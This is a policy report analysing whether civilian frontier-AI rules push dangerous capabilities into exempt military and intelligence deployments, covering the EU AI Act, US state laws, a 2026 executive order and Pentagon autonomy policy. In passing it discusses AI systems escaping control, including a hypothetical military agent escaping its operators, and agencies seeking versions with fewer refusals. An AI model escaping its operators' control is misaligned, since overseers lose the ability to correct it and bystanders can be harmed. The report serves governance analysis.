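# Will the most dangerous AI capabilities concentrate in the least regulated deployments?

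## The forecast and what would count as migration

Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable AI systems. Some require developers to assess how their systems could be misused, some require them to report serious incidents, and a few require outside checks. The rules apply mostly to companies that sell to the public and to other businesses, and largely don't cover armed forces and intelligence services. The European Union's AI Act excludes military, defence and national security uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that similar exclusions recur across the jurisdictions it studied.

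People have long worried that regulation moves hazards instead of removing them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) applies this worry to AI, arguing that risk shifts from regulated to unregulated domains and from visible to opaque actors, so harm seems to fall in the areas regulators monitor while it rises elsewhere. The military exemptions suggest a more specific forecast, that AI systems able to hack computer networks on their own, pick targets for attack or persuade people on a large scale will concentrate in military and intelligence deployments, where no outsider has to test them.

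### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. How near is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art. California's 2025 act uses a fixed threshold and, as Schwab and colleagues describe it, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A system can be dangerous without meeting either definition. For example, a small model that a contractor has trained only to find targets in drone video would probably meet neither. This report therefore uses a separate term, dangerous capability, for any ability of an AI system that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused the system or lost control of it.

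A deployment is a setting in which people use a model, with its own users, permissions and rules. ChatGPT on a private phone and ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, are two deployments even if they run the same model.

An evaluation regime is the set of rules and bodies that determine whether a system is tested for dangerous capabilities, who tests it, and what follows from the result. Schwab and colleagues report that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds.

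An outside evaluator is a tester that neither built the system nor will use it. This rules out the developer's own safety team and the army unit that tries a system before taking it into service. A defence ministry's test office that reports separately from the users is a borderline case. Civilian outside evaluation is itself limited, so any comparison with the military side has to start from a fairly low baseline. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that outside testers usually get limited time, technical information and access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most have never seen a developer's live internal systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats real independence as an unsolved problem, because the work is expensive and depends on access that the developer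 grants.

An exempt security use is a military, intelligence or other national security use that a civilian AI law leaves out of its scope. The EU exemption, quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, covers systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation does the work. A private contractor's system can therefore be exempt, but if the contractor also sells it to banks, at least the banks' use is not.

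### A conditional with two premises

The forecast is that dangerous capabilities will collect on the exempt side if two premises hold. The first is that civilian obligations bind, meaning that developers would build, sell or spend differently without them. The second is that exempt uses actually escape those obligations.

Either premise can fail. A duty to publish a document doesn't constrain a company that would have published it anyway. Schwab and colleagues, whose sample leaves out the United States and China, found that only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. They found no jurisdiction outside the EU that imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model's developer. An exemption on paper also gives an army little escape from regulation if the model it buys was already shaped to satisfy civilian law.

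The conclusion can also come true for reasons unrelated to the premises. States wanted to break into networks, find targets and influence foreign publics long before anyone drafted an AI law. Their use of AI for these purposes might grow just as fast without any civilian rules. Such growth is easy to confuse with the forecast migration, because both end with more dangerous AI in government hands.

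### What "concentrate" could mean

People who make or dispute the forecast can have three different claims in mind:

- **Peak capability:** the most capable hacking, targeting or persuasion system in existence belongs to an exempt user.
- **Share of use:** exempt users account for most of the dangerous use that takes place.
- **Untested use:** most dangerous use takes place in systems that no outside evaluator has tested.

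Three invented cases show that peak capability, a large share of dangerous use and a lack of testing need not occur together. Suppose an intelligence agency owns the best hacking system in the world, runs it twice a year, and lets an independent laboratory test every version. The exempt side then has the peak capability, but it accounts for little of the use, and that use is tested. Now suppose an army makes thousands of targeting decisions a day with a model that anyone can buy and that outside evaluators have already examined. The army accounts for a large share of the use, but its model is tested and isn't the most capable. Or suppose criminals do most of the world's automated hacking with modified open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most dangerous use would then be untested, but hardly any of it would be exempt.

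For general-purpose models in the United States, the public evidence runs against the peak-capability claim. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the directive that governs AI in American national security, orders agencies to close the gap between the AI their staff can use and the better AI available to the public. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build agents, no programming access and no link to an inbox.

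That evidence is about office tools, though. A system built to break into foreign networks would not be on GenAI.mil, and the directive provides for a classified annex. The peak-capability claim could therefore be true for cyber weapons even if it is false for chatbots.

Checking the untested-use claim requires a rule for what counts as tested. The sensible rule is to count a use as tested only if an outside evaluator examined the version in use, or one that doesn't differ from it in any way that matters to the danger. If outside evaluators test a model and an army then adopts it, only some of their findings may apply to the army's use. Schwab and colleagues point out that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. A finding that the model can write working attack code therefore applies to the military deployment too. But a finding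 that it refuses to write such code for strangers doesn't apply if the military version refuses less, and neither finding covers what the model can do once the army has connected it to classified data and weapons.

### How one-sided rules could move capability

For civilian rules to push capability across the line, somebody has to do something differently because of them. There are several candidates.

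In the simplest form of migration, developers withhold a feature from civilians but keep selling it to the state. Suppose a law imposes testing, reporting and liability on developers who publicly release a model that can attack networks. Removing that ability from the public product may be the cheapest way to comply. The developer has already paid to build it and can still sell it to a government customer that the law doesn't cover. Evidence of this would be an ability that disappears from the public version around the date a rule takes effect but remains in the government version.

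Agencies may also ask for versions without safeguards. In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered the use of models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. A usage policy is a developer's contractual limit on what customers may do, whereas developers train refusals into the model itself. The Intercept obtained a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the language, and the Pentagon says that no active contract contains the phrase. Google and xAI had earlier removed some model-level restrictions, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

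A version that refuses less may be no more capable underneath, but its users can get more out of it. So this channel mainly affects the share of use and the value of earlier tests. It is also weak evidence for the forecast as stated, because the limits that the Pentagon wants removed are largely the companies' own. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that OpenAI's terms banned military use until about two years earlier, and that Google dropped a comparable ban on surveillance and weapons work the following year. Civilian rules have moved capability if a law makes a company refuse the public something that it then sells to the state, but not if the company refuses out of caution or concern for its reputation, because the same sale would then have happened without the law.

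Firms can also set up defence-only product lines. The EU exemption gives them a reason to, since it covers only systems used exclusively for security, so a developer that splits a product into civilian and military versions can exempt the military one. American policy also allows separate systems. The White House directive lets agencies customise commercial AI or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. According to The Intercept, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed in July 2025 to build prototypes for the Pentagon under contracts worth up to $200 million each. However, a separate deployment may use the same model. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product that opened to the armed forces in August, but according to Semafor, OpenAI had agreed to offer them the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard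 guardrails.

The last possible cause of migration is cost. If compliance is expensive enough, investors and engineers may prefer work that doesn't require it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. It catalogues ways firms could lawfully avoid these costs by using the act's limits and exemptions, but concedes that there is little documentation so far of anyone doing so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will send AI development to lightly regulated countries, but criticizes that line of argument.

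Moving from civilian to defence work is different from moving to another country. The defence market has its own hurdles. The Department of War lists authorisations to operate, testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" it wants to remove. A €400,000 bill is also trivial to a company with a $200 million contract. If cost leads any companies to move, they will more likely be small firms than developers of frontier models.

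### The channel that runs the other way

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer has good reason to do it once. It trains the model for the civilian market, tests it under civilian rules, and then sells it to everyone, including the armed forces. In that case, the military gets its capability from the regulated civilian market, later than civilian users do, and the model has already been through at least some civilian testing.

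Current American policy relies on public release coming before military use. The Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. That leaves the department little time to run its own tests, so whatever the developer did before release matters more. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), the gap between civilian and military applications is unusually small in AI, and civilian advances are easy to repurpose.

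Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, argues that an exemption does not fully shield defence from civilian rules when both sectors use the same underlying technology. Rules on general-purpose models could change what exempt users can buy, and compliance costs in the supply chain can raise the price of military systems. Cheverton, a former official of the British defence ministry, presents this as a problem for the military. For the forecast, it means that strict civilian rules might slow regulated and exempt deployments together, in which case the exempt share need not rise.

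An agency may reuse a civilian model along with its test results and, in the same transaction, have the model's refusals removed. The results are then still evidence of what the model can do, but not of how it will respond to requests.

### Separating migration from independent growth

Migration is a shift of dangerous capability or use to the exempt side because civilian rules constrain it elsewhere. Independent growth is growth on the exempt side that would have happened without those rules. Either could raise the exempt share. The usual way to tell them apart is to look at how a similar activity that the rules never touched changed over the same period.

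In an invented example, exempt users account for 40 percent of some dangerous use, such as autonomous hacking, before civilian rules take effect, and 60 percent some years later. In a comparable use that civilian rules do not cover, the exempt share rises from 40 to 55 percent over the same period.

| Invented figures | Exempt share before | Exempt share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that civilian rules restrict | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
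| Comparable use that they leave alone | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Difference attributable to the rules | | | +5 points |

The comparison suggests that the rules account for 5 of the 20 points in the first row, and that the other 15 would have come without them, through larger defence budgets, a war or cheaper models.

The calculation assumes that, without the rules, the two shares would have risen by the same amount. This assumption, which economists call parallel trends, could easily be wrong here. If a war raised the demand for hacking more than the demand for the comparison activity, the hacking share might have risen by 18 points without the rules, and the rules would account for only 2. If it would have risen by 22 points without them, the rules held exempt use back. The assumption is more believable if the two shares moved together in earlier years, but that would not prove it.

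The comparison activity must also be unaffected by the rules, which is hard to arrange because of the porousness that Cheverton describes. Suppose the rules raise the price of every general-purpose model and so push the comparison activity 2 points towards the exempt side. Subtracting those 2 points removes part of the effect being measured, giving 5 when the true figure is 7.

Shares can mislead even when the subtraction is sound. Suppose there are 100 hacking operations, 40 of them exempt and 60 civilian. If the rules reduce the civilian operations to 27 and exempt users carry on as before, the exempt share rises to about 60 percent, although no operations have moved. The total has fallen to 67, yet a chart of shares would appear to confirm the forecast. Counts therefore matter as well as shares, and only a rise in exempt activity above what the comparison predicts is migration.

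It is also hard to establish a clean baseline from before regulation, because the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but takes full effect in stages. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* reports that European defence companies are already developing and deploying AI under the exemption while the European Commission is still finishing its guidance. Firms may also have adjusted before any duty applied to them.

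Stated motives are rougher evidence, and in the American case they suggest independent growth. The Department of War justifies its strategy by citing a race with adversaries and the speed of commercial progress. The obstacles it wants to remove are mostly the government's own procedures, along with its suppliers' usage policies. It does not present exempt deployments as a way to avoid civilian AI law. But companies may have different reasons from officials, and a developer could welcome the exemption even if nobody in the Pentagon had considered it.

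### What secrecy does to the evidence

Governments classify much of the information needed to replace the invented percentages with real ones. Schwab and colleagues ran into the same problem with laws. They left out defence altogether, reasoning that its rules are often unpublished and that nobody can tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. For civilian rules, they recorded an absence only after completing a search, and marked a case "coverage uncertain" when they could not complete one.

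*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the limited detail available on how the Pentagon's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which runs quick trials of generative AI, will test its systems. That criticism concerns what has been published, and some tests do exist that the public cannot read. Tucker reports that the military's ChatGPT went through months of security testing before approval, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports joint work on secret safety measures. The White House directive orders standard test methods for national security AI and provides for their publication only "where appropriate".

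Such reports also don't prove that there was an outside evaluation. Security testers typically check whether an enemy could break into the system or steal its data, which they can do without checking whether the system could break into somebody else's network. A report of testing also doesn't establish that the tester was independent of the users.

The more than 400 pages of contracts that The Intercept obtained are too incomplete to show whether Google's and xAI's systems run with less oversight than OpenAI's. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely, while the documents on Google and xAI contain no such section. But OpenAI's is the only contract in the set for deployment on classified networks, and the government has yet to hand over the equivalent documents for the others.

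Even a released document can be unreliable. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document with the "minimal refusal rates" clause was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and days later said the document was not the final version. The later agreement keeps the heading on testing the "Mission Models", but all the text beneath it is redacted.

Leaks and lawsuits also give a lopsided sample. Journalists request the documents they suspect will matter, and insiders leak what troubles them, so a harmless or well-tested programme is less likely to become public. Programmes that involve commercial suppliers leave contracts that a court can order released, while a system that an intelligence agency built in-house may leave none. The known cases will therefore include too many controversial commercial projects and too few of both the dull ones and the most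 secret ones. They will also include too many American projects, because the United States has a freedom of information law and newspapers that sue under it. A count of exposed programmes by country would largely measure how open each country is.

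## Which AI rules bind civilian developers and where they stop

Civilian rules can push dangerous capability towards armies and intelligence agencies only if those rules constrain developers. At the end of 2026, the main compulsory rules for frontier models are the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law whose main duties start a year later. The American federal government tests only the models that developers choose to submit.

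### What the EU requires

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. The strictest rules for models apply to providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure.

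The providers do this testing themselves. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code also asks them to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions. Picking targets for attack is not on the list of risks. The act still binds Meta, which did not sign the code, and Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

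The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date on, and providers of earlier models generally have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody could enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office gained that authority, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

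The office's power to evaluate models is the closest thing now in force to compulsory outside testing. According to Christoph, the office can use it when a provider's documents leave questions open or when its scientific panel raises an alert. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code. But this is a power to investigate, and a model doesn't have to pass any such check before release. The office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. The organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

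These rules require a company selling a frontier model in Europe to test it, and the company risks a large fine if it doesn't. They don't make any capability unlawful to sell, and the provider still decides whether to release the model. The rules are also very recent, so European enforcement can't have caused any growth in military use of AI before August 2026, though companies may have acted in anticipation.

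The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Annex III includes policing and border control, the civilian work closest to national security. Until December 2027, a supplier therefore gains little by presenting a police tool as a national security tool, beyond avoiding the act's bans on some practices, which already apply.

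### The word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Recital 24, in the act's explanatory preamble, gives two reasons: public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force and other military activities, and national security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties.

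"Exclusively" could describe the product, in which case a system with even one civilian customer is never exempt. Or it could describe each activity separately, so that an army using a civilian product only for military work is exempt whatever other customers do with it. The phrase "in so far" supports the second reading, as does the recital, which omits the word "exclusively". Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

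The recital covers several situations, illustrated here with hypothetical software that finds people in drone footage. If a company sells the software only to armies and a rescue service later borrows it to search for flood victims, the rescue work falls under the act, even if the loan is temporary. The rescue service, not the company, must then make sure the software complies. If the company sells it to both armies and police forces from the start, the company must make sure it complies, although the armies' use remains exempt. If the company sells it only to police forces and an army buys a copy, the army's use is exempt, with or without modification.

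Most large AI developers sell to everyone, so they resemble the company that sells to both armies and police. The exemption covers their military customers but not the developers themselves. In Verfassungsblog, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou concludes that developers who supply both public security and national security users will have to build at least two types of system, one that complies with the act and one that doesn't. The act doesn't require this, because a developer may sell the compliant version to the army as well. It has a reason to split the product only if the army wants something that the act forbids, or if the saving on compliance exceeds the cost of maintaining a second version. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that building security-only systems to avoid the act would be profitable.

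### Systems and models

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", and Recital 24 uses the same term without mentioning models. The act distinguishes a model, which is the trained component, from a system, which adds an interface and whatever else a user needs. The systemic-risk duties fall on the provider that places the model on the EU market. On a literal reading, a developer that sells a systemic-risk model in Europe must therefore evaluate it even if armies also use it.

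Two neighbouring paragraphs support the literal reading. Article 2(6) excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) uses the same terms for research and testing before a product reaches the market. The drafters therefore knew how to exclude models, but did not do so in the military paragraph.

A government could answer with another sentence of Article 2(3), which preserves the member states' powers over national security no matter who carries out the work. If the AI Office asked a provider how a defence ministry had adapted its model, the ministry could object that the question intrudes on those powers. That objection has some force, but it concerns what the office may ask about the military deployment and doesn't release the provider from testing the model it sells to everyone else. The ministry could also argue that there is little point in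 exempting a system while regulating its most important component. This argument is weak when the provider sells the same component to banks and schools, because the reasons for regulating it still apply when an army buys it too.

The literal reading is less useful against a model supplied only to the military. The duties begin when a provider places a general-purpose model on the market. A company that trained such a model under contract for one ministry and never offered it to anyone else could argue that it had not placed the model on the market. A model that can only find vehicles in satellite images is not general-purpose, so the model rules do not apply to it, and Article 2(3) exempts the system around it.

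EU law doesn't cover a Pentagon deployment in Virginia, but if the developer sells the same model in Europe, EU law requires it to evaluate that model for systemic risks. Findings about the model's capabilities also apply to the Pentagon's copy, so these evaluations provide some of the testing of American military AI. The requirement doesn't cover versions that the developer has retrained for the military and keeps off the European market.

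### The argument from EU case law

Some lawyers think part of the exemption may be invalid. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about national rules requiring communications companies to retain customer data, the EU's Court of Justice limited the national security exception to what governments do themselves. According to Verfassungsblog's account of the ruling, EU law applies once a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. The AI Act, however, exempts security work "regardless of the type of entity" doing it. Vogiatzoglou says this arguably contradicts the court's case law on the treaties, which outranks the act. If the court agreed, contractors could lose the exemption, and so could most military systems that run on commercial models.

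The member states chose the wording deliberately. In 2021, they had responded to the court's rulings by proposing an almost identical clause for a privacy regulation.

The case-law argument has a weakness, however. The court limited when a state can invoke national security to escape EU law that already covers an activity. It did not require the EU's legislators to regulate everything they could, and they left security systems out of the AI Act. The facts also differ, since a defence ministry that buys software isn't imposing an obligation on the seller. The argument looks stronger for an intelligence agency that compels a company to run a tool on its customers' data than for an army with a supply contract.

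Even if the exemption stands, its boundary is unclear. The court's definition of national security includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. But terrorism and cyberattacks can also be matters of public security, which the act covers. The court distinguishes national security from public security by how serious and specific the threat is. A supplier can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't yet know which threats its customers will face. Vogiatzoglou expects practice to vary between countries and cites the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

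A government that stretches the category in this way increases the share of AI use that is exempt, even if nobody builds or buys anything different. Data protection law limits what the government gains, because on the court's reasoning it still applies when a security system uses personal data that private companies collected. But that law doesn't require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities.

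### The Council of Europe and South Korea

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has drawn up a Framework Convention on AI that binds the states that join it. Those states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Verfassungsblog calls the national security exception hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion. Parties to the human rights convention remain liable under it if their security services' AI violates those rights.

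South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not apply to AI used only for national defence or national security. The government, not the supplier, makes the final decision on which AI qualifies, through a presidential decree. The word "only" has much the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU's exemption, so a general-purpose model on public sale remains covered.

### California's SB 53

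California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models above its computing threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires these larger developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

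The act does not require a model to pass any test. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and if its framework promises no outside testing, it can lawfully report that there was none. The legislature acknowledged in the act that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but objected that their reporting was inconsistent. The main change is that a company can now be fined for departing from its own framework. That is a mild constraint on a company with revenue above $500 million, and it gives such a company little reason to move its work to exempt deployments.

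The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes mass political persuasion and hacking tools under close human direction.

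The definition also leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Unlike the European exemption, this removes one source of risk from the developer's assessment but does not exempt any model, customer or company from the act. A developer that supplies the Pentagon still has to publish its framework and assess what the same model could do in civilian hands. But the developer may disregard the risk that the Pentagon will lawfully use the model to attack someone.

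Some military risks remain covered. The exclusion covers only the federal government, so it doesn't apply to a foreign defence ministry that buys the model. If a military AI agent escaped its operators' control and wrecked a hospital's network, a court might well decide that this was not lawful government activity. One kind of reportable incident, a loss of control that causes death or injury, doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. As the act is worded, a developer would have to report such an incident even if it happened during a military operation.

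Section 5(d) can cancel these duties, because a developer's contract with a federal body takes precedence wherever the act "strictly conflicts" with it. "Strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to obey both. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore override the duty to report a military incident to California. If a developer promised in its framework to apply certain safeguards in every deployment, a contract requiring a version without them would probably prevail too. The duties still apply if the contract does not address these matters.

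Under the ordinary provision for secrets, a developer may black out parts of its published documents to protect national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Section 5(d) has no such conditions. It lets a federal agency and its supplier switch off parts of a state law by private agreement, possibly in a document that the state never sees.

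### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. Registration has opened, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

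The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity but no clause on conflicts with federal contracts. A developer that had promised secrecy to a federal agency would have to rely on the act's redaction provision or argue that federal law overrides the act. On paper, New York's law therefore covers somewhat more government work than California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. The act defines the "persons" it binds as nongovernmental, so a federal agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under it.

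New York's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, which would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Such a ban could lead a developer to withhold a hacking model from the public and look for a government buyer. Amendments later removed the ban, leaving a duty to disclose and report.

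Illinois has gone further than either state on outside checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July as the first state law to require independent yearly audits of large developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but need not test the model.

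Illinois also excludes lawful federal activity, and its main provisions contain no equivalent of California's contract clause. The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of the documents a developer publishes, although the developer can set security rules for reading them. An outside auditor may therefore see passages that the developer has withheld from the public on national security grounds. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would create a national version of these audits, carried out by federally licensed auditors.

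The state laws may not survive in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government's scheme for testing frontier models is voluntary. Trump established it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening passage.

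According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together.

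The 30 days therefore come before a limited early release, and the public release may come later. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order gives nobody the power to block a release, and it expressly rules out being used as a basis for mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. If the NSA found that a model could break into power stations unaided, nothing in the order would stop the developer from releasing it. Ropes & Gray expects that companies that don't take part may still face informal pressure once their competitors do.

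The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA has a key role in the programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies are participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). These reports don't show whether the NSA has tested any particular model or what makes a model count as covered.

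The order makes the NSA the government's main tester of civilian models for hacking ability. The NSA knows the subject well, and because its benchmark is classified, developers can't easily train a model to do well on it. But independent researchers can't check the benchmark's methods. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it is likely to use the best hacking models itself, which makes its independence as an evaluator doubtful. Ropes & Gray adds that foreign developers may be unwilling to submit their models to an American intelligence agency.

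The scheme also changes who gets access to a model first. The Pentagon's procurement policy assumes that the public does. Under the June order, an intelligence agency can examine the strongest hacking models before any other trusted partner receives them. Access for testing isn't the same as permission to use a model in operations, and the order provides for conditions on use and disclosure. Still, the early access comes from the civilian testing scheme itself, so it can happen without any developer avoiding regulation.

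### Who must test what

None of the rules below mentions choosing military targets, so civilian testing duties give developers little reason to shift targeting work to exempt users, who already make up most of its customers. The rules cover hacking more fully than any other capability, so if civilian testing pushes any capability towards exempt users, it is most likely to be hacking.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What developers must test or assess | Role of outsiders | What is exempt |
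|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The model's capabilities and systemic risks | The AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint experts | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use; on a literal reading, not the models inside them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products | Whether the system meets the act's requirements | Compulsory for some systems | Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use |
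| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic risks, by the large developer's own framework | No minimum; the developer discloses how far they took part | Risks from lawful federal activity; duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Catastrophic risks, by the large developer's own framework | No minimum; the developer discloses how far they took part | Risks from lawful federal activity; government bodies |
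| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Catastrophic risks, by the large developer's own framework | Yearly audit of compliance, with no duty to test the model | Risks from lawful federal activity; government bodies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Framework complete in August 2026; unpublished as of 10 September | Nothing; developers may submit models for hacking tests | The NSA leads the testing | Any developer that does not volunteer |

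## What testing and review the exempt side has of its own

The forecast's second premise, that exempt uses are not evaluated, is only partly true of American weapons. The Pentagon requires extensive tests before an autonomous weapon enters service, whereas California lets the developer of a frontier model choose its own tests. But the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers only weapons, not AI for hacking or persuasion. Government staff and contractors do the testing, and the public rarely sees the results.

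### Which weapons need senior approval

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out the policy in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

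A drone that can recognise trucks is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a convoy and the drone attacks only that convoy. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to attack any military truck it finds in a valley, because a type of vehicle doesn't count as a specific group.

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, from three senior officials each time. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering in the review. Formal development begins only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and reviewed a preliminary design, so early research needs no senior approval. A prototype needs approval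 if forces use it in real operations, but not if they use it only in exercises.

An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The directive doesn't specify how large a change must be, which leaves a lot of discretion over software that developers update often.

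Four classes of weapon are excused from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles and vessels, or bases with people on them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it

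These weapons still need testing and ordinary approval, and their sponsors should document why senior review doesn't apply.

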